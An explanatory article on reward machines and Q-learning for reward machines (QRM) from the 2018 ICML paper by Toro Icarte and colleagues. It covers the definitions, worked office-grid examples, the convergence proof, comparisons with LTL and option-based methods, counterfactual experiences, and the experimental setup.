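# Reward machines and Q-learning for reward machines: the ICML 2018 paper by Toro Icarte, Klassen, Valenzano and McIlraith

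## What is a reward machine, and why show an agent its own reward function?

A reward machine is a small finite-state machine that encodes the reward function of a reinforcement learning agent. The agent is a program that learns by trial and error. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it learns to favor the actions that bring more reward in the long run. The reward function is the rule that produces those numbers. A reward machine splits this rule into stages. It reads events from the environment, such as "the agent is at the coffee machine", changes stage when the right ones occur, and outputs the reward that applies at that moment. Because the stages are explicit, the agent can read them and use them to learn faster.

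Rodrigo Toro Icarte, Toryn Klassen, Richard Valenzano and Sheila McIlraith introduced reward machines in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Stockholm that July. Valenzano worked at Element AI and the other three at the University of Toronto. Toro Icarte, then McIlraith's doctoral student, later wrote his dissertation on reward machines.

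Toro Icarte and colleagues start from an oddity in how textbooks set up reinforcement learning, where the agent begins without knowing how the environment responds to its actions or what its reward function is. It is reasonable to assume that the agent doesn't know the environment, since nobody can give a robot a complete model of a building. Assuming that it doesn't know the reward function is harder to defend, because no artificial agent senses reward the way it senses a wall. A person has to write code that computes the reward, even for a robot in a real office. The programmer then typically puts that code in a black box, so the agent can query it for a number but can't see the stages or concepts the programmer had in mind. McIlraith (2021), in the talk *Formal Languages and Automata for Reward Function Specification and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, called the remedy a simple idea: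 give the agent access to the reward function, and exploit its structure in learning.

### The reinforcement learning it builds on

The standard model of the problem is the Markov decision process, a tuple $\langle S, A, r, p, \gamma \rangle$. $S$ is the set of environment states and $A$ is the set of actions. The function $p(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $r(s, a, s')$ is the reward for that step. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is above 0 and at most 1, shrinks later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value in the 2018 experiments, a reward of 1 on the thirteenth step counts for $0.9^{12}$, or about 0.28, at the outset, so the agent does better by earning it sooner. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state, and the reward for reaching it, depend on the current state and action but not on earlier ones.

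A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for an optimal policy, which maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards from every state. One way to find one is to learn the optimal Q-values. The optimal Q-value $q^*(s,a)$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. Choosing the action with the highest optimal Q-value in each state gives an optimal policy.

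Q-learning estimates the numbers from experience. The tabular version keeps one entry $\tilde q(s,a)$ for every pair of state and action, and after each step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$ it corrects that entry:

$$\tilde q(s,a) \leftarrow \tilde q(s,a) + \alpha \left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} \tilde q(s',a') - \tilde q(s,a) \,\right]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far an update moves the entry toward the new estimate. Suppose the entry is 0.5, the step earned no reward, and the best entry in the next state is 0.8. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the new estimate is 0.72, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ the entry moves a tenth of the way there, to 0.522. In this way, a reward at the end of a route spreads back, step by step, to the states that lead to it.

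The maximum in the formula refers to the best next action, even if the agent takes a different one. Q-learning is therefore off-policy, meaning that it can learn the value of one way of acting from experience gathered while acting in another. This property is important for reward machines. The agent commonly explores by taking a random action with some small probability $\varepsilon$ and the best-looking action otherwise. Tabular Q-learning converges to an optimal policy if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. A table is impractical for large or continuous state spaces, so a neural network (a deep Q-network, or DQN) replaces it, but convergence is then no longer guaranteed.

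### The definition, and a cup of coffee

To write a reward machine, a designer first fixes a set $\mathcal{P}$ of events, high-level facts that are true or false at each step. The machine is then a tuple $\langle U, u_0, \delta_u, \delta_r \rangle$:

- $U$ is a finite set of machine states, and $u_0$ is the one in which the machine starts.
- $\delta_u : U \times 2^{\mathcal{P}} \to U$ takes the current machine state and the set of events that are true now, and returns the next machine state.
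- $\delta_r : U \times U \to [S \times A \times S \to \mathbb{R}]$ takes the old and the new machine state and returns a reward function.

The labelling function $L : S \to 2^{\mathcal{P}}$ detects events by mapping each environment state to the set of events true in it. When the agent takes action $a$ and goes from $s$ to $s'$, the machine moves from $u$ to $u' = \delta_u(u, L(s'))$, and the agent receives the reward $\delta_r(u,u')(s,a,s')$. An agent that reads its reward function therefore also needs the labelling function, which the designer has to supply. This requirement later drew criticism.

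Each output of $\delta_r$ is a reward function, so one stage of a task could reward speed and the next could reward closeness to a target. The paper's examples, however, are "simple" reward machines, in which every transition outputs a constant.

The running example is an office building drawn as a grid, in which the agent can move in four directions. The agent picks up coffee by stepping on either of two cells and mail by stepping on a third, and it delivers what it carries by stepping on the office cell. Some cells contain decorations, which the agent breaks if it steps on them. Four other cells are labeled A, B, C and D.

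Take the task "bring coffee to the office without breaking a decoration". Its machine has four states. In $u_0$ the agent has no coffee. Coffee moves the machine to $u_1$ and a decoration moves it to $u_2$; anything else leaves it where it is. From $u_1$ the office leads to $u_3$ with a reward of 1, and a decoration again leads to $u_2$. Both $u_2$ (failure) and $u_3$ (success) loop on themselves forever with reward 0. Here are two short episodes, one successful and one failed:

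| Episode | The agent steps on | Events true | Machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | empty floor | none | $u_0 \to u_0$ | 0 |
| | coffee | coffee | $u_0 \to u_1$ | 0 |
| | empty floor | none | $u_1 \to u_1$ | 0 |
| | office | office | $u_1 \to u_3$ | 1 |
| Failed | coffee | coffee | $u_0 \to u_1$ | 0 |
| | decoration | decoration | $u_1 \to u_2$ | 0 |
| | office | office | $u_2 \to u_2$ | 0 |

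(A pedantic reader may notice that the condition on the edge from $u_1$ to $u_3$ is "office" alone, so a decoration standing on the office cell itself would cost nothing. The grid has no such cell, and the authors tightened the condition in their later version.)

### The same thing as a program

A second task has the agent visit A, B, C and D in that order, over and over. McIlraith's slides place the machine for it next to the ordinary code that a programmer would write, a function of a dozen or so lines with one global variable, `count`, which starts at 0. The two correspond line by line:

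| Test in the program | What the program does | Edge of the machine |
|---|---|---|
| `count` is 0 and the agent is at A | sets `count` to 1, returns 0 | $u_0 \to u_1$ on A, reward 0 |
| `count` is 1 and the agent is at B | sets `count` to 2, returns 0 | $u_1 \to u_2$ on B, reward 0 |
| `count` is 2 and the agent is at C | sets `count` to 3, returns 0 | $u_2 \to u_3$ on C, reward 0 |
| `count` is 3 and the agent is at D | resets `count` to 0, returns 1 | $u_3 \to u_0$ on D, reward 1 |
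| none of these | returns 0 | each state loops on itself, reward 0 |

The variable `count` and the machine state store the same information. The agent can't see `count` when the reward function is a black box, but if it is given the machine, it knows which stage it is in and can work out what reward it would have received for a step at any other stage. The paper's learning algorithm, QRM, uses these hypothetical rewards.

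### Why the same step can earn 0 or 1

The step onto D earns 1 if the agent has already been to A, B and C on this round, and 0 otherwise. The environment state, action and next state are the same in both cases, so the reward is non-Markovian, meaning that it depends on what happened earlier. Ordinary Q-learning fails on such a reward. A learner that sees only its position has a single table entry for the step, but receives 1 on some visits and 0 on others. A worse problem is that the right direction to walk from the middle of the building depends on which letter comes next, which the learner can't tell from its position.

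The cure is to put the machine state into what the agent observes. Formally, the 2018 paper builds a new Markov decision process, the cross-product, whose states are pairs $\langle s, u \rangle$ of an environment state and a machine state. Its transition probabilities are

$$p'(\langle s',u'\rangle \mid \langle s,u\rangle, a) = \begin{cases} p(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } u' = \delta_u(u, L(s')) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

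and its reward is $r'(\langle s,u\rangle, a, \langle s',u'\rangle) = \delta_r(u,u')(s,a,s')$. The environment half of the pair moves as randomly as it always did, and the machine half follows from it with certainty. Everything the reward depends on is now in the pair, so the reward is Markovian again, and a policy earns the same expected reward in the cross-product as in the original problem. Any standard method will therefore run on it. The price is size: a grid of 100 cells with a four-state machine gives 400 pairs to learn about.

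*Enabling Markovian Representations under Imperfect Information* traces this approach to Bacchus and colleagues, who in 1996 solved problems with non-Markovian rewards by generating an equivalent Markov decision process whose optimal policy is also optimal for the original problem.

### What a machine can express, and what it cannot

Every Markovian reward function fits in a machine with one state: the designer hangs the whole function on that state's self-loop. A charge of 0.01 per move plus a reward of 1 for reaching the mail would be an example. (This takes the general kind of machine. By the 2018 definition, a simple machine with one state has only one transition pair and so outputs the same constant forever.)

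A reward machine can also express a non-Markovian reward if the reward depends only on which regular expressions the history of events matches. A regular expression is a pattern built by sequence, choice and repetition. For example, the coffee task can be written as any number of steps without coffee or decorations, then coffee, then any number of steps without the office or decorations, then the office. Loops, if-then rules, subtasks that can be done in any order, and safety constraints can also be expressed this way.

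A reward machine cannot count without limit. *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) gives an example using a grid with letters on some cells. In each episode the agent can observe the letter A some random number of times $N$, after which a B replaces it, and the task is to see A $N$ times, then B, then C exactly $N$ times. The counts $0, 1, \dots, k$ are $k+1$ different histories, so a reward machine with $k$ states must be in the same state after at least two of them, say three A's and five A's. From then on it processes both histories identically, so it will reward three C's after both or after neither.

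The impossibility depends on $N$ having no upper limit. If $N$ never exceeded ten, a larger machine would work, and the patrol machine already counts to three. The 2018 paper's example of what a reward machine cannot express, "counting how many times a proposition has been true", therefore holds only when the count is unbounded. Tasks other than counting can also need more than a finite number of states. Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a rescue robot that must retrace its own safe route back to the start, so it has to remember a path that could be any length. Toro Icarte and colleagues noted that going further would take an external memory and left it to future work, which others have since taken up.

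### Earlier ways of telling an agent about its task

Researchers had long wanted to give the agent knowledge of its task. Most earlier proposals defined a language for tasks and then generated a reward function from a sentence in it, whereas the 2018 paper works with the reward function directly. How much this adds depends on which earlier proposal it is compared with.

The oldest are sequences of subgoals. In 1992 Satinder Singh trained a separate policy for each subgoal, with a gating function that learned when to switch from one to the next. Andreas, Klein and Levine (2016), in *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches*, gave the learner less information. A policy sketch is a list of names, such as "get wood" followed by the crafting step, with no information about what the names mean. The learner trains one subpolicy per name and reuses it in every task whose sketch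 has that name. Each subpolicy also has to learn when to end its part by taking a special STOP action. Sketches are less work for the designer than a reward machine, which needs a detector for every event.

But a sketch lists subtasks in one fixed order, even when the order does not matter. To make a bridge in the Minecraft-like world of Andreas and colleagues, the agent needs iron and wood before it uses the factory, and it can collect them in either order. When Toro Icarte and colleagues rewrote the ten tasks of that world as reward machines, they could drop an unnecessary ordering from six of them. A reward machine allows either order by branching. The office machine for "deliver a coffee and the mail" has one path where the agent gets the coffee first and another where it gets the mail first, and the two paths meet in a state where the agent only has to reach the office.

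Linear temporal logic (LTL) was the more serious alternative. It extends ordinary logic with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", so that "avoid bad states until you reach the goal" becomes a short formula. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) argues for LTL with an example in which an agent chooses between two actions. The first passes through a bad state once and then reaches the goal. The second usually reaches the goal without touching a bad state, but with probability $p$ the agent enters one and stays there forever. The designer wants the highest chance of reaching the goal without ever touching a bad state, which always favours the second action. With a discount factor of 0.8, a reward of 1 at the goal and a penalty for every step in a bad state, any penalty above 0.16 produces the right choice when $p$ is 0.1,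 but no penalty does when $p$ is 0.3. A stuck agent receives the penalty at every step, for a discounted total of five times the penalty. At $p = 0.3$, the second action's expected penalty is therefore 1.5 times the single penalty on the first route, so raising the penalty makes the second action look even worse by comparison.

Littman and colleagues solve this by making the reward depend on whether a bad state has already occurred, and penalizing only the first encounter. This requires one bit of memory, which a two-state reward machine could hold. They then proposed a variant of LTL whose operators expire with a fixed probability at each step, because plain LTL can be impossible to learn. No finite number of trials can distinguish an action that keeps the agent safe forever from one that almost does.

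*Teaching Multiple Tasks to an RL Agent using LTL* (2018), by the same four people, is the closest predecessor. It appeared in the same week at another conference in Stockholm and describes an algorithm named LPOPL. The algorithm works on tasks written as co-safe formulas, those whose truth can be settled in a finite number of steps. After each step, LPOPL "progresses" the formula by removing what the agent has achieved and keeping the rest. For example, "eventually $p$, and then eventually $q$" becomes "eventually $q$" once $p$ has happened. The remaining formula plays the same role as a machine state. LPOPL keeps a separate Q-value function for every task and every possible remainder, updates all of them off-policy at every step, and provably converges to optimal policies in the tabular case. Removing needless orderings of subtasks helped here too, raising the best achievable reward on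 the ten Minecraft-like tasks by 8%.

Much of what is good about reward machines was therefore already in LPOPL. Reward machines mainly add more flexible rewards. LPOPL gives a reward of 1 when the agent satisfies the formula and 0 at all other times, while a reward machine can attach different amounts, or entire reward functions, to different stages. It can also reward a task that never ends, such as the patrol, once per round. In LPOPL, the tasks "$b$ then $c$" and "$d$ then $c$" both leave $c$ after their first step and so share one Q-value function for it, but the 2018 definition of reward machines has no way to mark a state in one machine as equivalent to a state in another.

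Researchers had already used finite-state machines in reinforcement learning, and the paper credits the hierarchical abstract machines that Ronald Parr and Stuart Russell published in 1998. Those machines describe the policy and so restrict what the agent may do, whereas a reward machine determines only the agent's reward and leaves every action open.

### The definition of 2022

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) later changed the definition in *Reward Machines*, the long version of the paper, which the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published in 2022. They call the new definition cleaner. It adds a set $F$ of terminal states, so an episode ends when the agent delivers the coffee or breaks a decoration. In the old version, the machine stayed in $u_2$ or $u_3$ and output zeros forever, which gives the same total reward. Never-ending tasks have an empty $F$. The labelling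 function now takes the full step $(s,a,s')$, so events can concern actions as well as places.

The larger change moved reward functions from transitions to states. In the 2018 version, a reward function was assigned to each transition $(u,u')$. In the new version, it is assigned to the state the machine is in before the step: $\delta_r : U \to [S \times A \times S \to \mathbb{R}]$. In automata theory, this is a change from a Mealy machine, with outputs on the edges, to a Moore machine, with outputs on the nodes.

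This looks like a loss, since in state $u_1$ of the coffee machine the reward should be 1 for reaching the office and 0 for anything else. It isn't one, because the reward function on $u_1$ receives the whole step $(s,a,s')$. It can run the labelling function on that step, work out which edge the machine is about to take, and return the reward that used to belong to that edge:

$$\delta_r'(u)(s,a,s') = \delta_r\big(u,\, \delta_u(u, L(s,a,s'))\big)(s,a,s')$$

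Any machine of the old form can be converted to the new form this way, with one reward function per node instead of one per edge. The conversion builds the labelling function into the reward, so a different labelling function requires a new conversion. This method does not work for machines that output plain numbers, because a fixed number cannot vary with what happens in a step, and putting outputs on the edges of these machines sometimes saves states. The authors therefore left simple reward machines in the Mealy form, with a number for each combination of machine state and events.

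## How does Q-learning for reward machines work, and why does it reach the best policy?

Q-learning for reward machines (QRM) keeps a separate Q-value function for each machine state and updates all of them after every step. Plain Q-learning on the cross-product updates only one entry per step, for the machine state the agent is actually in. QRM therefore learns faster from experience but needs more computation per step.

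### The algorithm from top to bottom

QRM takes as input the events, the labelling function, the discount factor and a list of reward machines, one for each task. All the tasks share one environment. Toro Icarte and colleagues explain the algorithm with three office tasks: deliver coffee, patrol A to D, and deliver both coffee and mail. Their machines have 4, 4 and 5 states, so QRM sets up 13 Q-value functions. An episode then goes like this:

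1. QRM picks a task. The 2018 version works through the list in order, so the agent delivers coffee in the first episode, patrols in the second, delivers coffee and mail in the third, and then starts again.
2. The task's machine starts in $u_0$ and the environment in some initial state $s$.
3. The agent chooses an action $a$ by the $\varepsilon$-greedy rule, using only the Q-value function of its current machine state.
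4. The agent takes the action and arrives in $s'$. The labelling function returns the events that are true there.
5. The learning loop runs through all 13 machine states. For each one it works out what reward and what next machine state this step would have produced if the machine had been in that state, and it updates that state's Q-value function accordingly.
6. The machine of the current task moves to its actual next state, and the agent goes back to point 3, until it hits the time limit or a dead end in the environment.

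Write $\tilde q^{\,o}_j$ for the Q-value function of state $j$ in the machine for task $o$. The update in point 5 is

$$\tilde q^{\,o}_j(s,a) \leftarrow \tilde q^{\,o}_j(s,a) + \alpha \left[\, r(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} \tilde q^{\,o}_k(s',a') - \tilde q^{\,o}_j(s,a) \,\right]$$

Here $s$, $a$ and $s'$ come from the step the agent took, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are the learning rate and discount factor as before. From state $u^o_j$, the machine would have moved to $u^o_k = \delta^o_u(u^o_j, L(s'))$, and the reward function for that transition is $r = \delta^o_r(u^o_j, u^o_k)$. If $s'$ is a dead end, the term with $\gamma$ drops out.

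The maximum has subscript $k$, not $j$, because in $s'$ the agent would already be in machine state $k$ and would choose its next action with that state's Q-values. Those Q-values are therefore the right measure of the value of $s'$. This connects the 13 functions. For example, when a step reaches the coffee machine, the update to the "no coffee yet" function uses the "has coffee" function's Q-values there, so it includes the value of having coffee.

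### A step into the office without coffee

Let all values start at zero, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 1$, so that each update simply overwrites the old value. The agent is working on the coffee task, has no coffee yet, and steps from a corridor cell into the office. These are the 13 updates:

| Task | Machine state in the update | Next machine state | Reward | New value of the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
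| Coffee | no coffee yet | the same | 0 | 0 |
| | has coffee | finished | 1 | 1 |
| | failed; finished | the same | 0 | 0 |
| Patrol | all four states | the same | 0 | 0 |
| Coffee and mail | has neither; has coffee only; has mail only; finished | the same | 0 | 0 |
| | has both | finished | 1 | 1 |

The agent earned no reward, but two of its Q-value functions now reflect that this step completes a delivery. The next time the agent steps into that corridor cell, the "has coffee" value of that move becomes $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, even if the agent still has no coffee or is patrolling. It may therefore have learned the way to the office by the time it first picks up a coffee.

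Plain Q-learning on the cross-product learns only the 0 in the first row. The agent would have to find coffee and then carry it back to the office by chance before any entry rose above zero.

### Why one step counts for every stage

QRM can reuse steps this way because the machine state does not affect how the environment responds. Moving east from a given cell leads to the same places with the same probabilities whether or not the robot has coffee, so one observed move is a fair sample for every stage of the task.

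In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026) study a setting where using each step to update every machine state fails. In their simulated gene therapy, a patient's symptom level rises with probability 0.75 at each step until the agent has visited certain gene sites in a certain order, and after that it falls with probability 0.75. A finite-state machine tracks the visits, so the effect of an action depends on the machine's state, and a step from before the sequence is complete is a misleading sample for the stage after it. They therefore update only the machine states that share the current state's dynamics.

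The benefit also depends on what the designer puts in the environment state. In the office grid, the agent's position is enough, and only the machine records whether the agent has coffee. Suppose the environment state also had a flag for carrying coffee. A step into the office with the flag off would then update the value for the machine state "has coffee" with the flag off. This update would be correct but useless, because that combination never occurs.

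### The convergence theorem

Toro Icarte and colleagues state in Theorem 4.1 of the 2018 paper that QRM converges to an optimal policy for every task in its list as the number and length of the episodes go to infinity. Their proof, a single paragraph in the supplement, reduces QRM to ordinary Q-learning.

Let $(s,a,s')$ be a real step and $u_j$ any machine state of one task. If an agent in the cross-product took action $a$ at $\langle s,u_j\rangle$ and reached environment state $s'$, it would be at $\langle s',u_k\rangle$, because $\delta_u$ determines the next machine state. It would also receive exactly the reward that QRM computes. The QRM update is therefore the same as a Q-learning update on the cross-product for the experience $(\langle s,u_j\rangle, a, \langle s',u_k\rangle)$. Q-learning converges to the optimal Q-values of the cross-product, so each $\tilde q_j$ converges to the optimal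 Q-values for $u_j$. An optimal policy for the cross-product is optimal for the original task.

The rest of the work is in the older theorem. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that tabular Q-learning converges with probability 1 if rewards are bounded, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rates satisfy

$$0 \le \alpha_i < 1, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \alpha_i = \infty, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \alpha_i^2 < \infty$$

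where $\alpha_i$ is the rate at the $i$-th update of a given entry. The rates $1/2, 1/3, 1/4, \dots$ would do. Their sum is infinite, so an estimate can travel as far as it needs to, while the finite sum of squares makes the noise from random outcomes die away.

Watkins and Dayan's proof uses an imaginary card game. Each card records one experience, and the cards are stacked in order, with the initial Q-values on the bottom card. To take action $a$ in state $x$, a player searches down from the top for a card that matches both, then flips a coin whose probability of heads is that card's learning rate. On heads, the player collects the card's reward, moves to its next state, and continues with only the cards below. On tails, the player discards the card and looks for another match. Watkins and Dayan show that the best achievable values in this game are exactly the current Q-learning estimates,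 and that the game comes to resemble the real environment as the deck grows, so the estimates approach the true values.

QRM changes many entries per step, while the basic theorem covers changing only one. Watkins and Dayan discuss this case and say that the proof needs no substantial change as long as the conditions on the learning rates still hold. In the card game, each level of the deck then has more than one action to replay.

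The 2018 proof mentions exploration, which the $\varepsilon$-greedy rule provides, but omits the learning rates. This small gap matters in practice because the gridworld experiments in the same paper set $\alpha$ to 1 throughout, which falls outside the theorem's conditions. This does no harm in a grid where every move has a certain outcome, since a single sample of a move gives complete information about it. With random outcomes, a constant rate would keep the estimates fluctuating forever. The definition also allows $\gamma = 1$, but Watkins and Dayan extend their result to that case only if the process is certain to end in an absorbing goal state. A patrol that earns a reward every round has no such end.

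QRM needs less exploration than the theorem seems to require. Because each step updates every machine state, it is enough for the agent to try each action in each *environment* state infinitely often, at any stage of any task.

The theorem does not bound how quickly the algorithm learns. Researchers have since derived such bounds for other algorithms. Many of these bounds concern regret, the reward that an agent loses during learning compared with an optimal policy. In *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret*, Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues (2024) give two algorithms with regret bounds for agents that maximise average reward and can observe the machine state without knowing the machine. They also derive a lower limit on regret for deterministic machines. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines* (2024) covers machines with random transitions.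 Its bound grows, up to logarithmic factors and smaller terms, as $\sqrt{HOAT}$, for episodes of $H$ steps, $O$ possible observations of the environment, $A$ actions and $T$ steps in total. The number of machine states does not appear in this expression, so in principle a task with more stages need not take more experience to learn, as one would hope if the agent learns about every stage from each step.

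*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) presents an algorithm that estimates the environment's transition probabilities once, for all machine states together, and computes the values from them. *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options* (2026) gives the first finite-time guarantee for average-reward Q-learning in hierarchical reward machines. The error is at most $\epsilon$ after a number of rounds on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors. But each round updates every entry in the table, which an agent walking through a building can't do.

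### Why options can settle for a longer route

Plain Q-learning on the cross-product has the same guarantee as QRM, so Theorem 4.1 is not a reason to prefer QRM. The guarantee does distinguish QRM from hierarchical reinforcement learning, the standard way to exploit a task's structure.

The 2018 paper compares QRM with a hierarchical method built on options. An option consists of a set of states where it can start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a set of states where it ends. Toro Icarte and colleagues defined one option per event, so "get coffee" ends when the agent reaches a coffee machine and "go to the office" ends at the office. The agent learns all the options in parallel and off-policy, training each to reach its event as soon as possible. It can learn them fast because each is a short problem, much easier than the whole task. It also learns a higher-level policy that chooses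 which option to start next.

The trouble is in "as soon as possible". Suppose one coffee machine is 2 steps away from the agent and then 8 steps from the office, while another is 4 steps away and then 3 from the office. With $\gamma = 0.9$:

| | Near machine | Far machine |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to the coffee | 2 | 4 |
| Steps from there to the office | 8 | 3 |
| Total steps | 10 | 7 |
| Value for an option that earns 1 at the coffee machine | $0.9^1 = 0.9$ | $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$ |
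| Value in QRM's "no coffee yet" function | $0.9^9 \approx 0.39$ | $0.9^6 \approx 0.53$ |

The option goes to the near machine, and more training won't change that, because the near machine is the best solution to the option's own task. The higher-level policy can't correct the choice, since it can only start "get coffee" and wait. On the map in McIlraith's slides the loss is larger. The best route takes 10 steps to a coffee machine and 3 to the office, for a total of 13 and a discounted reward of about 0.28. The options take 7 and then 18, for a total of 25 and a discounted reward of about 0.08.

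The paper's other hierarchical baseline uses the reward machine to remove options that cannot lead to a reward at the current stage. This keeps the agent from fetching mail when it needs coffee, but the "get coffee" option still doesn't take into account what the agent must do after it gets the coffee.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) had described the problem years earlier. It calls a policy recursively optimal if each part is the best solution to its own subtask, and hierarchically optimal if the whole is the best that the given hierarchy permits. In Dietterich's example, a robot must leave a room by one of two doors and reach a goal next door, with a reward of −1 per move. If its subtask is only to leave the room, the robot takes the nearest door, even where that makes the whole trip longer. The best possible total reward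 from the upper door to the goal is −2, and from the lower door it is −6. If the programmer adds these numbers as rewards for ending the subtask at each door, the robot chooses correctly. But the programmer has to guess them, and an earlier algorithm that improved the guesses had to solve the whole problem repeatedly.

QRM learns these numbers during training. When the agent reaches a coffee machine, the term $\gamma \max_{a'} \tilde q_k(s',a')$ adds the value of being at that machine with coffee. In the table's example, that value approaches $0.9^7 \approx 0.48$ at the near machine and $0.9^2 = 0.81$ at the far one. The values in the "no coffee yet" function therefore also depend on the part of the trip after the agent gets coffee.

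Another repair, which Dietterich credits to Sutton, Precup and Singh, is to let the higher-level policy choose single actions as well as options. This restores convergence to an optimal policy, but it also brings back the large search that the options were supposed to avoid. Dietterich notes that the options may then even slow learning down.

Toro Icarte and colleagues still used options in their 2022 paper, which adds a method called hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM). HRM derives the options automatically from the machine, one for each pair of connected machine states. The machine for coffee and mail has nine, including the self-loops. Each option gets a bonus for causing its own transition, and the designer can add a penalty for causing a different one. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this approach "myopic", and it fails on the coffee example in the same way.

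### Neural networks, and the cost of updating everything

For continuous environments, such as a box full of moving balls, the 2018 paper offers DQRM, which replaces each of the Q-value tables with a neural network and leaves the rest of the algorithm as it was. The networks learn by Double DQN. An ordinary deep Q-network stores experiences in a replay buffer, draws random batches from it, and adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to reduce the squared error against a target. A second copy of the network, with parameters $\theta'$ that change only now and then, supplies the target and keeps it steady. Taking the maximum over noisy estimates tends to pick out those that are too high, so Double DQN selects the next action with one copy and evaluates it with the other:

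$$r + \gamma\, \tilde q_{\theta'}\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} \tilde q_{\theta}(s',a')\big)$$

In DQRM, the reward machine again determines $r$ and the networks in this target for a given machine state. The authors also use prioritised replay, which draws an experience more often if the networks predict it badly. Since one experience trains many networks, its priority depends on their average error.

Theorem 4.1 does not apply when a neural network replaces the table of Q-values, because it rests on a proof by Watkins and Dayan that needs a table. Watkins and Dayan note that Watkins showed in 1989 that Q-learning may fail to converge with other representations. Toro Icarte and colleagues also worried that a network trained on experience from a different task could become unstable, but they saw no sign of this in their experiments.

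With or without networks, QRM does more computing per step than plain Q-learning: 13 updates instead of 1 in the office example, and each task on the list adds more. The updates within a step don't depend on one another's results, so they can run in parallel, as they did in the authors' implementation. For very large numbers of machine states, the authors suggest updating only a random subset at each step. The convergence argument should still hold, since every entry still gets infinitely many updates, provided that the algorithm doesn't choose the subset based on the step's outcome, which would bias the sample. Corazza and colleagues make the same point about their own restricted updates, for which they fix the set of states before the environment responds.

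### Counterfactual experiences

In the 2022 paper Toro Icarte and colleagues recast QRM as "counterfactual experiences for reward machines", or CRM. It keeps a single Q-value function $\tilde q(s,u,a)$ over the cross-product, as plain Q-learning does, but feeds it more data. After each real step from $s$ to $s'$, CRM generates one experience for every machine state $v$:

$$\big(\langle s, v\rangle,\; a,\; r_v,\; \langle s', v'\rangle\big)$$

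Here $r_v$ is the reward that this step would have earned with the machine in state $v$, and $v'$ is the machine state that would have followed. One of these experiences is real, and the others are synthetic, showing what would have happened if the machine had been in a different state. The coffee machine has two non-terminal states under the 2022 definition, so each step yields one real experience and one synthetic one.

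When q-values are stored in tables, CRM and QRM are the same algorithm. Cutting CRM's table $\tilde q(s,u,a)$ into one slice per machine state gives QRM's separate functions, and both algorithms make the same updates to each slice. CRM's convergence proof is shorter than the 2018 proof for QRM. Watkins and Dayan's argument applies directly because the next state in every experience, including the synthetic ones, is drawn with the correct probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$.

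QRM and CRM differ when they use neural networks. QRM trains a separate network for each machine state, while CRM trains one network that receives the machine state as part of its input. CRM's network has to represent the behaviour for all stages at once, and the authors needed a wider one to match QRM. They left the trade-off between many small networks and one large one to future work.

CRM is much easier to implement than QRM, though. It adds two lines to the pseudocode of tabular Q-learning, and with a deep method the programmer only has to put the extra experiences in the replay buffer. It therefore works with any off-policy learner, including deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which handles continuous actions such as the force on a robot's joint. The authors did not see how to combine QRM with DDPG.

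The most similar method outside this line of work is hindsight experience replay, a 2017 method that relabels a failed attempt as if the place where the agent ended up had been its goal. CRM relabels with machine states instead of goals, so it can handle tasks that a single goal state cannot express, such as running laps or reaching one ball without touching others. The advantage of hindsight replay is that its policy can generalise to goals that the agent never trained on. Toro Icarte and his colleagues knew of no way to do the same for an unseen reward machine.

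## What did the experiments show, and how well have they held up?

Plain Q-learning on the cross-product also reaches an optimal policy eventually, so the case for QRM depends on how fast it learns in practice. Toro Icarte and colleagues designed their 2018 experiments to test whether learning all the parts of a task in parallel, off-policy, reduces the experience an agent needs, and whether QRM finds better policies than hierarchical methods, which also split a task into parts.

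They compared QRM with three baselines:

- Q-learning on the cross-product, which learned each task separately.
- Hierarchical learning with one option per event, such as "get coffee".
- The same hierarchical method, with the reward machine removing options that can't lead to a reward. At the start of the patrol, for instance, the only sensible option is "go to A".

All three baselines could observe the machine state, so a non-Markovian reward didn't handicap any of them. The authors also built the options to respect each task's constraints. For example, an agent on its way to the mail avoids decorations.

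### Two grids and a box of balls

In every 2018 experiment the agent had to learn several tasks, each with a reward of 1 for completing it and 0 otherwise. The authors paused learning every 100 steps in the grids and every 1,000 in the continuous world to test the agent on all the tasks. They divided its discounted reward by the best achievable, so a score of 1 means optimal behaviour.

| | Office world | Minecraft-like grid | Water world |
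|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Maps | 1 map, 30 trials | 10 random maps, 3 trials each | 10 random maps |
| Training steps | 50,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Q-values stored in | tables | tables | networks of 6 layers with 64 units each |
| Best method | QRM | QRM | DQRM |

The office tasks were to deliver coffee, deliver mail, deliver both, and patrol A to D, all without breaking a decoration. This patrol ended at D, unlike the endless one described earlier. QRM soon learned to do all four tasks optimally. The hierarchical methods settled on worse policies because an option heads for the nearest coffee machine regardless of what comes next. Q-learning did not find an optimal policy within the 50,000 steps.

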